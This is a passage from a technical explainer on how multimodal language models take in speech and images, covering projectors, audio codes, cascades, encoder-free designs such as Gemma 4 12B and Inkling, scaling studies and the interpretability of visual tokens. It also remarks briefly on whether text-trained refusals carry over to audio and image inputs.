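Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder that doubles both figures. It was trained on 40 million hours of audio, transcribed by the company's own speech recogniser, and it shortens the spectrogram 16-fold. Each vector covers 160 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech need about 63 vectors. Ten hours of audio take up 225,000 positions, which fits within the model's limit of about 256,000 tokens. At Whisper's rate, the same recording would need 1.8 million.

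For long recordings, the input must also indicate when each sound occurred. Qwen3-Omni encodes the time in each vector's position number. The team found that this made the numbers too sparse in long videos, so Qwen3.5-Omni also inserts text timestamps at random intervals in the audio. Part of its audio input therefore consists of ordinary word embeddings.

Speech models can still fail badly on long recordings. Xie, Gaido and colleagues (2026), in *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following*, tested a model on 21 of them. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. When a neural network chose where to cut the audio, the model repeated itself on two recordings, which raised the overall error rate from 15.8 to 101.6 percent. Cutting the audio into fixed 30-second pieces avoided the problem and gave an error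 rate of 14.2 percent.

### Shortening the sequence and projecting it

The simplest speech projector stacks neighbouring vectors and passes them through a small MLP. Ma and colleagues join five Whisper vectors end to end, which makes one list of 6,400 numbers, and then compute

hₘ = W₂ ReLU(W₁ [z₅ₘ₋₄; …; z₅ₘ] + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each result hₘ is an audio token, a vector that represents a slice of sound and takes up one position in the language model's input. Ten seconds of speech become 100 audio tokens. With Vicuna as the language model, the projector has about 21.5 million weights, close to the number in LLaVA-1.5's projector.

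Ma and colleagues trained only this projector and computed the loss only on the transcript. Training their best system took four hours on four GPUs. Another version, whose encoder had already been trained on the same collection of audiobooks, had a word error rate of 2.30 percent on clean recordings and 4.53 percent on harder ones. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) still describes training the projector first, with everything else frozen, as the common recipe.

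Shortening speech by a fixed factor gives a fast speaker fewer vectors per word than a slow one. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM-based ASR with Mixture of Experts and Dynamic Downsampling* (2026) describes an alternative in which a small network first predicts how many text tokens the speech contains. The projector then produces four vectors for each predicted token. Speech predicted to contain 32 tokens would get 128 vectors whether it lasted eight seconds or twelve.

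Learned queries can shorten encoded speech much further. BLIP-2's Q-Former reduces any picture to 32 vectors, but a fixed number suits recordings poorly because a long recording would lose far more detail than a short one. *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides the encoder's output into windows of 17 vectors, each covering about a third of a second, and applies a Q-Former with a single query to each window. Ten seconds of speech become about 30 audio tokens, in the same order as the sounds.

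| Ten seconds of speech as | Per second | Total |
|---|---|---|
| waveform measurements | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| spectrogram frames | 100 | 1,000 |
| Whisper encoder vectors | 50 | 500 |
| Qwen3-Omni audio tokens | 12.5 | 125 |
| audio tokens after fivefold stacking | 10 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni audio tokens | 6.25 | about 63 |
| SALMONN audio tokens | about 3 | about 30 |
| text tokens in the transcript | 3 to 3.5 | 30 to 35 |

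SALMONN uses about as many audio tokens as the transcript has text tokens, but the two don't match one to one. Its windows have a fixed length, so a boundary can fall in the middle of a word.

To train SALMONN, Tang and colleagues froze both of its encoders and the language model, and trained only the Q-Former and LoRA, a set of small matrices that modify a frozen network's behaviour. These made up about 0.24 percent of the weights. After training on transcription, captioning and similar tasks, the model sometimes transcribed the audio when it was instructed to do something else. Tang and colleagues restored much of its ability to follow instructions by reducing LoRA's influence, having the model write 12 stories about audio clips, and training it on those stories for 12 steps. Training even a small share of a model's weights on narrow audio tasks can therefore change how it responds to instructions.

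### Discrete audio codes

The projectors described so far can output any vector. Another method converts sound into a fixed set of symbols. The software compares each encoder vector zₜ with a learned list of vectors c₁, c₂, …, called a codebook, and keeps only the number of the nearest:

codeₜ = the k for which ‖zₜ − cₖ‖ is smallest

Each code becomes a new entry in the language model's vocabulary, with its own row in the embedding table. According to Ma and colleagues, SpeechGPT, a 2023 system, is a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned to use codes from a speech encoder called HuBERT. The main advantage is that the model can also output codes, which another network turns back into sound. The drawback is that the language model can't distinguish between sounds that have the same code.

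The model looks up a vector for each code in an embedding table, as it does for each word. But the rows for codes are new, so the model's earlier training on text, including any training to refuse, never used them.

Published scores don't settle whether codes work worse than continuous vectors. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models on VoiceBench, a collection of spoken instructions. Two models that use codes, GLM-4-Voice and Moshi, scored 56.5 and 29.5. Two that use continuous vectors, VITA-1.5 and Qwen2-Audio, scored 64.5 and 55.8. But these four are built on different language models, and all except Qwen2-Audio also learned to speak. Lu and colleagues consider models that speak harder to train. The Qwen-Omni models use continuous vectors for the sound they take in and codes for the speech they produce.

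### Supplying a transcript

Whisper can already write down what someone said, so a system can give the language model the transcript as well as the sound. *DeSTA* (2024) introduced a model that does this. In its successor, DeSTA2.5-Audio, a Q-Former with 64 queries draws on four different depths of Whisper's encoder. The software places the 64 resulting vectors in front of the transcript's ordinary word embeddings:

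h₁, …, h₆₄, t₁, …, t_L

For ten seconds of speech, about a third of the vectors the language model receives are word embeddings. Because the words arrive as text, the other vectors don't need to encode them and can carry tone, speaker and background sound.

Lu and colleagues also tried to preserve how the language model responds. They wrote a text description of each clip, covering the words, emotion, speaking speed and other features, and had Llama 3.1 8B respond to it. They then trained only the Q-Former and its projection, so that the frozen Llama would give the same response to the audio. Training used 7,000 hours of audio. On a test of following formatting instructions, their model scored 93.9 percent, about the same as Llama working from transcripts, while SALMONN scored 36.9 percent.

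A cascade gives the language model only the transcript. Developers can upgrade each part separately and check the transcript for harm before the model answers. A harmful spoken request also reaches the model as text, the kind of input its refusal training covered. But the system loses everything the transcript leaves out, and it cannot recover from a misheard word.

Cascades are hard to beat on tasks that require only the words. A cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.5 on VoiceBench, ahead of DeSTA2.5-Audio's 74.5. But on tasks about emotion and other aspects of delivery, DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 63.7 percent and the cascade 40.5 percent. The VoiceBench result is part of a wider performance gap between spoken and written questions.

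Some speech models behave almost like cascades even though they receive no transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models with cascades built on the same language model, which removes differences in reasoning ability. The speech model Ultravox almost always agreed with its cascade about the topic of a spoken news item. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its cascade less often, so the resemblance depends on the speech model's design.

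Billa also added background babble from other voices, as loud as the speaker. The strongest cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of the three tasks. The speech in these tests was synthetic, and the models were older than Qwen3-Omni.

### Training through the output or against the embedding table

Most speech projectors are trained with the captioning loss on the language model's output, using a transcript in place of the caption. Each training step therefore has to run the whole language model forwards and backwards. This loss does not pull the audio tokens towards word embeddings.

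Mohapatra, Zanon Boito and Calapodescu (2026), in *SpeechMapper*, instead trained a projector to reproduce the word embeddings themselves. Their first stage needs only the language model's embedding table. The projector learns to output the table's embedding for each token in the transcript, in order.

The two sequences differ in length. SpeechMapper produces about 63 vectors for ten seconds of speech, while the transcript might have 33 tokens. The developers therefore fill the remaining 30 positions with the embedding of a padding token, which the language model can ignore. This forces the projector to move the words towards the front of the sequence. The loss is

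loss = α MSE(words) + (10 − α) MSE(padding) − γ cosine

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the output and the target embedding. The first padding token counts as a word, so that the projector learns where the sentence ends. The developers set α to 5 and γ to 100.

Their second stage connects the projector to the frozen language model for only 1,000 steps and combines the two kinds of loss:

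loss = (1 − σ) × output loss + σ × embedding loss

The first stage took four days on four V100s, an older type of GPU, and the second about an hour and a half on one A100. This is more computation than Ma and colleagues used, and SpeechMapper's projector is much larger, with 277 million weights. But the computation needed for the first stage doesn't grow with the number of layers in the language model.

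After the first stage alone, SpeechMapper with Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 62.3 percent of one set of questions about spoken passages. A second stage that used only transcription data raised this to 72.3 percent, while a second stage that included question answering raised it to 87.9 percent. A cascade with the same language model scored 85.6 percent.

Keeping the embedding loss in the second stage made transcription worse but helped the model follow instructions. When Mohapatra and colleagues adapted the projector on transcription with the output loss alone, Llama's word error rate on clean speech was 2.9 percent, but it answered translation requests in the requested language only 56.6 percent of the time, often writing English instead. SALMONN had shown the same tendency to fall back on the task it was trained for. With both losses, Llama's error rate rose to 4.9 percent, but it answered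 in the requested language 87 percent of the time. The benefit was much smaller with another language model, EuroLLM, where the share of answers in the requested language rose from 81.9 to 85.2 percent.

The developers also measured how closely a vector must match a word embedding for the model to read it as that word. They added small random amounts to every number in the embeddings of a written sentence and asked the model to repeat it. Amounts between 0.001 and 0.009 barely affected Llama, but amounts between 0.01 and 0.09 raised its word error rate from 1.4 to 180 percent. EuroLLM's rose only from 3.9 to 13.4 percent. Kielian and colleagues' speech projector succeeded even though its vectors were far from every word embedding. Llama's result need not conflict with this, because random changes move an embedding in arbitrary directions, whereas training through the output searches for vectors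 that work.

### What training on transcripts keeps and loses

Whisper's training rewards transcribing the right words but not detecting that the speaker sounded angry. The encoder may still retain information about how the speaker sounded. Billa fitted linear models to Whisper's vectors to predict loudness and pitch, and measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In the last encoder layer, R² was 0.96 for loudness and 0.67 for pitch, only slightly lower than in the first layer.

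The models use less of this information than they keep. In the final layer of Ultravox's language model, R² for pitch was 0.31, but removing the directions that encode pitch and loudness lowered the model's accuracy at recognising emotions in television dialogue only from 40.8 to 37.7 percent. Billa concludes that the training objective is the bottleneck, since the models keep acoustic information but largely fail to use it.

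One remedy is to replace Whisper with a self-supervised encoder, which learns from recordings without transcripts. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SALMONN-2* that labelled data limits what an encoder learns to represent. Their model uses a single self-supervised encoder and combines the vectors from all its layers, because early layers tend to represent sound, middle layers the speaker and later layers meaning. They found that such an encoder matched or beat specialised supervised ones.

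Which type of encoder works best depends on the setup. Ma and colleagues got their best transcription from a self-supervised encoder that had been further trained on transcribed speech. But in SpeechMapper's first stage, the two self-supervised encoders had word error rates of 15.5 and 21.0 percent on clean speech, compared with 9.4 percent for a supervised one. Because that stage gets no help from the language model, it may depend more on the encoder having already learned to connect speech with text.

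WhisperPro keeps Whisper and changes what it has to preserve. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, took a vector from the middle of Whisper's decoder for each token of the transcript. They call these vectors prosody embeddings, prosody being the rhythm, pitch and stress of speech. An added network must rebuild the original spectrogram from the transcript and these vectors:

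loss = transcription loss + MSE(rebuilt spectrogram, original spectrogram)

Two readings of the same sentence have the same transcript but different spectrograms. The network can reconstruct both spectrograms accurately only if its vectors encode the difference between them.

About 1,000 hours of training were enough to change the vectors considerably. A small classifier could identify the speaker's emotion from them 69.6 percent of the time, up from 41.0 percent with the original Whisper. When Cui and colleagues divided pitch into ten ranges, the classifier picked the right one 50.3 percent of the time, up from 34.1 percent. Transcription also improved. The word error rate fell from 4.43 to 1.96 percent on a collection that WhisperPro had trained on, and from 13.66 to 12.89 percent on one it hadn't, which is the fairer test.

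Cui and colleagues then built a speech model, TextPro-SLM, that receives WhisperPro's transcript as ordinary word embeddings. It places a single vector in front of them, the projected average of all the prosody embeddings. Ten seconds of speech become 30 to 35 word embeddings and one vector that does not come from a word. After training on emotion, gender, age and accent, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 64.8 percent on tests of these four attributes, compared with 53.2 percent when the vector came from the original Whisper. Adding a prosody vector for every five text tokens raised the average only to 65.8 percent.

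## Models that drop the separate encoder

The designs described so far partly fix in advance what the language model can learn from a picture or a recording. CLIP's training favours features that help match images to captions, and BLIP-2's Q-Former passes on 32 vectors regardless of what the user asks. An encoder-free model passes pixels or sound through a light projection into a single network, which learns to process text, images and sound together. If a training question depends on the small print on a label, the loss on the answer can adjust every weight between the pixels and the reply.

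Developers can get part of this benefit by continuing to train the encoder, as the Qwen team did with Qwen3-VL. Dropping the encoder also simplifies the system. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that a single model replaces several separately trained parts, and that the modalities can interact from the first layer. Replies can also start sooner, because the language model doesn't have to wait for an encoder to process the image. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) cite encoder-free models in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that cut the wait for the first token by up to 69 percent, though other efficiency changes contributed.

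### Fusion timing, input form and the encoder

Descriptions of these models often conflate three separate choices: when training first combines the modalities, whether the inputs are continuous or discrete, and whether the model has a separate encoder.

The terms early and late fusion usually refer to when images enter training. In late fusion, developers train a language model on text and add images afterwards, as with LLaVA. In early fusion, the training data includes images from the start. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) uses the terms this way, and all its models, including the early-fusion ones, have a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder. Late fusion is also possible without an encoder. Brown and colleagues added images to an already trained text model through little more than a linear projection.

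Other writers define the terms by architecture. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) reserve "early fusion" for models that map every modality into one shared space without independent encoders. They class Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, as mid-fusion. None of Liew and colleagues' models would count as early fusion by that definition. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the American company Thinking Machines Lab described one of its models as "encoder-free early fusion", a phrase that makes it easy to confuse the two properties. The definition by timing is more useful here because it allows an early-fusion model to have an encoder or not.

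Models also differ in the form of their input. Meta's Chameleon, a 2024 model with 34 billion parameters, represents a picture as discrete codes from a fixed list, much as SpeechGPT represents sound. Chameleon is a standard example of early fusion, but it still depends on a separately trained network, the image tokenizer, to convert pictures into these codes.

The first well-known encoder-free model was Fuyu-8B, which Adept released in 2023. It projected image patches directly into the language model. EVE and SOLO followed in 2024. These models handled only images and text. Harwath and colleagues describe Gemma 4 12B and Inkling, both from 2026, as the first large open-weight models to take in text, images and sound without encoders.

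| Model | When images join training | Form of image input | Separate image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | after text training | continuous | yes, pretrained |
| Chameleon (2024) | from the start | discrete | separately trained tokenizer |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | during main training | continuous | yes, frozen |
| Gemma 4 12B (2026) | during main training | continuous | no |
| Inkling (2026) | during main training | continuous | no |

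### Gemma 4 12B

Google DeepMind trained Gemma 4 12B from scratch without encoders, while its sibling models kept theirs. The software cuts a picture into patches of 48 by 48 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 6,912 numbers. A single matrix W converts the list x to the width of the model's embeddings, which is 3,840:

h = LayerNorm(W x + p)

The vector p gives the patch's row and column, and LayerNorm rescales the result to a standard range. A 960 × 672 pixel image becomes 20 × 14 = 280 visual tokens.

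This projection maps the 6,912 numbers in a patch to 3,840. It has 35 million parameters and replaces an encoder with 550 million. A matrix of that shape needs only about 26.5 million, so the total probably includes the position vectors. Because the output is smaller than the input, at least 3,072 independent ways of changing a patch's pixels have no effect on the visual token. Training determines which changes are lost as it adjusts the rest of the model.

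A visual token in Gemma 4 12B also describes only its own patch. Information from the rest of the image can reach it only through attention in the language model's layers.

Sound goes through even fewer steps. The software cuts the recording into slices of 40 milliseconds, each with 640 measurements of air pressure, and another matrix projects each slice to 3,840 numbers. That matrix has about 2.5 million weights, while the audio encoder in the smaller Gemma 4 models has 305 million. Ten seconds of speech become 250 audio tokens, twice as many as in Qwen3-Omni. Without a spectrogram, the model has to learn to compute how much energy the sound has at each frequency. A single matrix can't do this because energy depends on the squares of the measurements.

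Gemma 4 12B does well on images for its size. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, it scored 69.1 percent, 7.8 points below Gemma 4 31B, which has an encoder. On MMLU-Pro, a comparable text-only test, it scored 8.0 points below the larger model. Its lower score on images may therefore be due more to its smaller language model than to the missing encoder.

The results for speech are weaker. The 12B model averaged 41.5 on translation from six languages into English, measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations. Gemma 4 E4B, which has an audio encoder and an effective size of only 4.5 billion parameters, averaged 41.0. Harwath and colleagues also cite a benchmark by James Ding in which Gemma 4 12B transcribed GigaSpeech, a collection of varied English recordings, with a word error rate of 23.9 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for E4B.

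### Inkling and its "patch encoder"

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model, in July 2026. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so the model uses only 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for any one token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes images as "encoded via a hierarchical patch encoder", while Harwath and colleagues call the model encoder-free. Both refer to the same small module. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), it consists of several linear layers that merge pixels step by step until one vector remains for each patch. In the smaller Inkling-Small, a four-layer MLP turns each 40-by-40-pixel patch (4,800 numbers) into a vector of 4,096 numbers.

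The module encodes each patch by turning its pixels into a vector, but it processes every patch alone, whereas a vision transformer relates the patches to one another through dozens of attention layers. The module is also much smaller than such an encoder. A similar one that Brown and colleagues built had about 40 million parameters, a tenth as many as their encoder. For comparing designs, Inkling counts as encoder-free because the language model has to relate the parts of a picture to one another.

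Inkling's sound input is discrete, but not in the same way as codes from a codebook. For each slice of 100 milliseconds, the software measures the energy in each frequency band and rounds it to one of a fixed set of levels. Every level in every band has its own learned vector, and the model adds these up:

h = Σ_b e(b, level_b)

The sum runs over the frequency bands b. Rounding each band separately allows far more combinations than a single code per slice, so it loses less detail.

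Unlike Inkling, its successor has a separate vision encoder. Brown and colleagues report that this model, Inkling 2 Small, came out in November 2026 and that its encoder has 292 million parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the new model's higher scores to improvements at every step of training, so the scores don't show how much the encoder contributed.

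### What the scaling studies found

Released models differ in data, size and training, so comparing them can't isolate the value of an encoder. Brown and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, trained every part of their models from scratch on the same data. They compared the models at equal lifetime compute, which counts the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train all parts, including the encoder. Their language models had between 0.6 and 6.4 billion parameters. The main score was an average over 16 sets of questions about pictures.

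With a language model of 1.7 billion parameters and a compute budget of 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the version with an encoder scored 44.4 percent and the encoder-free version scored 39.0 percent. The difference was largest on questions about charts and written text in pictures, where the scores were 38.2 percent with an encoder and 25.2 percent without one. At every size, encoder-free models needed about three times as much compute to match those with an encoder. The two kinds of model did about equally well on text-only tests.

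Brown and colleagues tested whether an encoder helps because of its earlier training, because it reserves weights for images, or because it works before the language model does. Earlier training made little difference. An encoder that began with random weights and learned alongside the language model did as well as pretrained ones. Enlarging the shared language model by the encoder's 0.4 billion weights did not help either, and left the score slightly below 39 percent.

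Reserving weights for images did help. The researchers put the same 0.4 billion weights into extra MLPs in the first eight layers of the language model, and let only visual tokens use them:

hidden state ← hidden state + MLP(hidden state) + m × MLP_image(hidden state)

Here m is 1 for a visual token and 0 for a text token. This model scored 45.0 percent, about the same as the one with an encoder. The score was 35.1 percent when the extra weights were in the last eight layers instead, and 42.3 percent at best when they were in the first eight but were also used for text. These results partly support the case for encoder-free models. A model can learn to process images without a pretrained encoder, but it learns more efficiently if some of its early weights are used only for images.

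The penalty also depends on how the pixels enter the model. When a module like Inkling's processed small pictures, the score fell to 35.9 percent. The same module matched the encoder when it compressed pictures of 640 by 640 pixels into 256 tokens. Each token then covered a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, the size Inkling-Small uses.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, expect the penalty to disappear. They trained 11 sizes of mixture-of-experts model, with 71 million to 2.4 billion active parameters, both with a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder and with a simple patch projection. For each compute budget C they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve through these points:

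lowest loss = E + K / C^γ

E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and γ controls how quickly the rest shrinks. For text, the two designs had almost the same curve. For data with images, the encoder-free models had a higher loss throughout the measured range, but it fell faster as compute increased. At the largest measured budget, they needed about 1.6 times as much compute to match the loss of the models with encoders.

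The extrapolated curves cross at 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with an 80 percent interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²². Developers often train a smaller model on more data than is optimal because it is cheaper to run. With five times the optimal amount of data, the predicted crossing rises to 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. Both figures are far below the roughly 10²⁵ FLOPs that Chen and colleagues estimate for Kimi K2.5, a recent flagship model.

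Brown and colleagues' largest budget was 2.9 × 10²² FLOPs, nearly five times the first of these predictions, and their encoder-free models still trailed. But that total isn't directly comparable with the prediction, because Chen and colleagues count only the language model's work on batches that include images, and 70 percent of Brown and colleagues' training sequences contained only text. About 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs of the largest budget went to images and their captions, which is within the interval for the first prediction and below the second prediction. The second prediction fits these models better. The 4-billion-parameter model was trained on up to 306 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for text models puts the optimum at about 20.

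The two studies disagree about the trend. Brown and colleagues found a penalty of about three times at every size, while Chen and colleagues found one that shrinks as compute grows. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues kept the encoder the same size while the language model grew, so it became a shrinking share of the system. In their study of model size, Brown and colleagues enlarged the encoder in proportion. The type of language model may also matter. In Chen and colleagues' encoder-free models, visual tokens concentrated on fewer experts, which may have provided some of the reserved capacity that Brown and colleagues had to add by hand.

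The kind of image also matters. Chen and colleagues predict that encoder-free models will catch up first on science and mathematics problems, whose images are mostly text, symbols and simple diagrams. They expect captioning and reading text in photographs to take much longer. Brown and colleagues trained on captioned pictures, and reading text was among their encoder-free models' weakest areas. The point at which encoder-free models would catch up is still an extrapolation, and Brown and colleagues' results show no sign of it if encoders grow along with language models.

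A 2025 study by Shukor and colleagues found that encoder-free models matched or slightly beat those with encoders. Brown and colleagues got a different result, which they attribute to two choices in the earlier study. Its low learning rate may have made the encoder learn too slowly, and its main measure averaged losses on text and images, which hid the difference on images.

Liew and colleagues, at the Japanese company Noetra, kept the encoder throughout and varied when pictures first appeared in training. Each model received the same 56 billion tokens of text and captioned pictures. Introducing the pictures late (late fusion) gave a lower loss on captions, but the advantage shrank from 0.159 in a model with 300 million parameters to 0.095 in one with a billion. In the law they fitted, the advantage is inversely proportional to the square root of model size, so a model four times as large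 would have half the advantage.

Those figures come from an extreme schedule that ended with only captioned pictures and ruined the model's performance on text. A milder schedule, in which captioned pictures made up 78 percent of the final stage, gives a fairer comparison. Its advantage on captions fell from 0.100 to 0.063 between the same two sizes, while its penalty on text stayed at about 0.13. The lower caption loss also did not consistently improve scores on tests of visual understanding. Brown and colleagues likewise found that delaying pictures lowered scores, even when the total number of pictures stayed the same. Both studies favour early fusion, but neither result is a reason to remove the encoder.

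### Encoders inside the language model

A separate speech encoder produces the same vectors for a recording regardless of the text or picture that comes with it. Harwath and colleagues tested whether the early layers of Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small do the same. They gave each model 1,000 recordings, first with a neutral sentence and a grey gradient, then with other instructions or a photograph. At each layer, they compared the audio tokens' hidden states using a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same arrangement.

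In Gemma 4 12B, the similarity stayed well above 0.9 through the first 12 of its 48 layers and then fell gradually. Visual tokens showed much the same pattern when the researchers changed the caption in front of a picture. The early layers mixed the modalities very little, although they could have done so.

In a second test, Harwath and colleagues used 1,142 multiple-choice questions that require both a picture and a recording. They ran the text, picture and recording through the early layers separately, joined the hidden states at a chosen layer, and let the model continue from there. Joining them at any layer up to the 12th barely affected accuracy, which was normally 40.4 percent for Gemma 4 12B and 43.8 percent for Inkling-Small. Joining them at later layers reduced Gemma's accuracy to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and Inkling-Small's to about 37 percent. Inkling-Small's audio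 and visual tokens changed little with context even in later layers, so it seems to combine the modalities mainly in the special tokens that mark where one input ends and the next begins.

The early layers also repeat the steps of a speech encoder. By the third layer of Gemma 4 12B, the hidden states had a similarity of 0.95 to a log-mel spectrogram, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The model had learned to compute something close to the spectrogram that Whisper's software supplies as input. Similarity to speech sounds peaked at layer 8 and to individual words at layer 9. From layer 10 on, the hidden states came to resemble the meaning of the whole sentence.

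Experiments on other models support this account for images. Chen and colleagues found that visual tokens moved away from their input vectors much earlier in encoder-free models than in models with an encoder, while text tokens changed in almost the same way in both. In Brown and colleagues' encoder-free model, visual tokens kept changing through layers 4 to 13.

This ability can appear suddenly during training. In Chen and colleagues' encoder-free models, the loss on data with images fell slowly, then dropped sharply. Over the same period, the share of attention to visual tokens at layer 12 of one model rose from 0.217 to 0.645. The researchers suggest that text tokens at first attend little to the visual tokens, which don't yet contain anything useful. The visual representations then improve slowly, because they affect the loss only when text tokens attend to them. A pretrained encoder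 avoids this stage by supplying useful vectors from the beginning.

Encoder-free models therefore still do the encoding, but in layers that also process text instead of in a separate module. None of these experiments tested whether sharing those layers helps refusals carry over from text to images.

The encoders that form inside the language model do worse than separate encoders on some tasks. Harwath and colleagues used the first 12 layers of Gemma 4 12B as a speech encoder. These layers recognised speakers and emotions about as well as established encoders, but their word error rate in transcription was 9.6 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the large version of HuBERT. On ten image classification tests, the best of the early layers averaged 58.4 percent, compared with 73.6 percent for a small SigLIP 2 encoder.

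The 12 early layers also have more parameters than one modality needs. Harwath and colleagues trained smaller networks to imitate these layers on sound alone. A network with 200 million parameters, about 7 percent of the original 2.73 billion, kept most of the performance, although its word error rate rose to 12.0 percent. The researchers suggest that developers could start the early layers from a pretrained encoder's weights, or train them to imitate one, instead of training each new model to process images and sound from scratch.

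## Whether projected images and speech resemble words to the model

The captioning loss rewards vectors that make the right caption probable, whether or not they resemble words. There are two views of why a language model can use these vectors. One is that vision and language models organise concepts alike, so a simple map can translate a picture of a dog into something the language model already treats as "dog". The other is that the vectors stay in a region separate from word vectors, and the model can use them because training either found vectors that already worked or adjusted the model to use them.

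The difference matters for safeguards, because a refusal learned on written descriptions is more likely to cover pictures if the first view is right.

### One matrix between two frozen models

The classic evidence for translation comes from *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022). The researchers connected an image encoder to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters trained only on text. They kept both networks frozen and trained only a single matrix between them. A matrix can rotate, stretch or flatten a set of vectors, but it can't rearrange them in more complicated ways. They reasoned that GPT-J would describe pictures well only if the two networks already had similarly structured concepts.

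With CLIP as the encoder, the system wrote captions and answered questions about as well as a version whose encoder and language model were also tuned. The extra tuning often made results worse.

CLIP had learned from captions, so its vectors might already have been language-like. Merullo and colleagues also tried NFRN50, which had learned to sort pictures into named categories, and BEIT, which had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures without any text. All three encoders conveyed visual properties equally well, such as whether an animal is large or small, but BEIT was much worse at conveying exact categories, such as hippo rather than elephant. Image vectors and language therefore share some structure even when the encoder has had no training on language, but that structure is coarse.

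The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because NFRN50 supplied 2 vectors per picture, CLIP 144 and BEIT 196. BEIT did worst despite having the most vectors, so a shortage of them can't explain its result. GPT-J could also guess from its own text, so after writing "the beach" it might add a sandcastle that it had not detected. More fundamentally, the experiment measured captions, not where the vectors ended up. The matrix for CLIP has about 12.6 million weights and was trained on about three million captioned pictures, so it might have learned a separate mapping for each common object without relying on a shared arrangement of concepts.

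*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) supports the translation view with an intervention. For each word, its method finds the vector that, when added to a hidden state, most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. The researchers took such vectors from a text-only model, rotated them and added them to the visual tokens of a multimodal model. This changed which object the multimodal model identified in the picture, but only in the region where they had added the vector. At least some directions that stand for words in one model can therefore change what another model identifies in a picture.

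### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

Researchers have also tried to read visual tokens directly. EmbeddingLens finds the rows of the embedding table with the highest cosine similarity to a visual token. LogitLens treats the token's hidden state as if it came from the last layer and finds the vocabulary entries with the highest scores. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentLens* that neither method makes the right comparison, because a row of the embedding table has no context and the output vocabulary suits only the last few layers.

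Their own method compares visual tokens with words as they appear in sentences. They ran 2.99 million short image descriptions through a language model and stored the words' hidden states at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples of each vocabulary entry per layer. For any visual token, the method finds the five stored states with the highest cosine similarity to it. For example, a patch showing a church tower might match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

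GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words was related to the patch. A word counted as related if it named something visible in the patch, an associated idea or something elsewhere in the picture. GPT-5's judgments matched those of human annotators in 84.4 percent of 1,020 cases.

Across 15 models and all the layers tested, 68 percent of visual tokens had at least one relevant word among their five nearest neighbours. The figure was 32 percent with the EmbeddingLens method and 24 percent with LogitLens. Nine of the models were built by combining each of three frozen language models with each of three encoders, and the other six were released systems such as LLaVA-1.5. Tokens from DINOv2, an encoder trained only on pictures, were also highly interpretable.

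Visual tokens at the input most resembled text from the middle layers. When Krojer and colleagues connected SigLIP to the language model OLMo, most of the input visual tokens' nearest text neighbours came from layer 8. With Qwen2 as the language model, most came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual tokens were in. A projected patch of a clock is therefore more like the hidden state that "clock" reaches after several layers than the embedding table's entry for "clock", because the encoder has already done processing similar to what the early layers do for text. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) also found that visual tokens are rich in meaning from the start, while text tokens acquire theirs gradually.

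This resemblance depends on what the projector was trained to do. In one pairing of OLMo and CLIP, 72.3 percent of visual tokens were interpretable, and replacing the MLP projector with a single matrix made almost no difference. But when the researchers trained the projector only on questions about whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, the share fell by 34.2 percentage points, and no token kept any of its original neighbours. Training the projector for captioning therefore moves visual tokens closer to words, but training it for another purpose may not.

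LatentLens has other limits. All the stored text describes visible things, so a visual token can only match words of that kind. The method also only ranks neighbours, so even the nearest one can be far from the token. Most importantly, Krojer and colleagues did not test whether a token's neighbours affect what the model writes.

In November 2026 the researchers added a correction. Three of the released models had shown sharp drops in interpretability at some layers because of hub neighbours, a few stored hidden states that were nearest to most visual tokens regardless of the picture. They removed the hubs by standardising each dimension (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation) separately for the visual tokens and the text. At every layer, roughly 50 to 80 percent of the three models' visual tokens were then interpretable. The correction strengthened the result but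 also changed what it means, because subtracting separate averages removes any overall distance between pictures and words.

### The modality gap

That overall distance is the modality gap, which Liang and colleagues described in 2022 in models such as CLIP. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures it as the distance between two averages:

gap = ‖(mean of image vectors) − (mean of text vectors)‖

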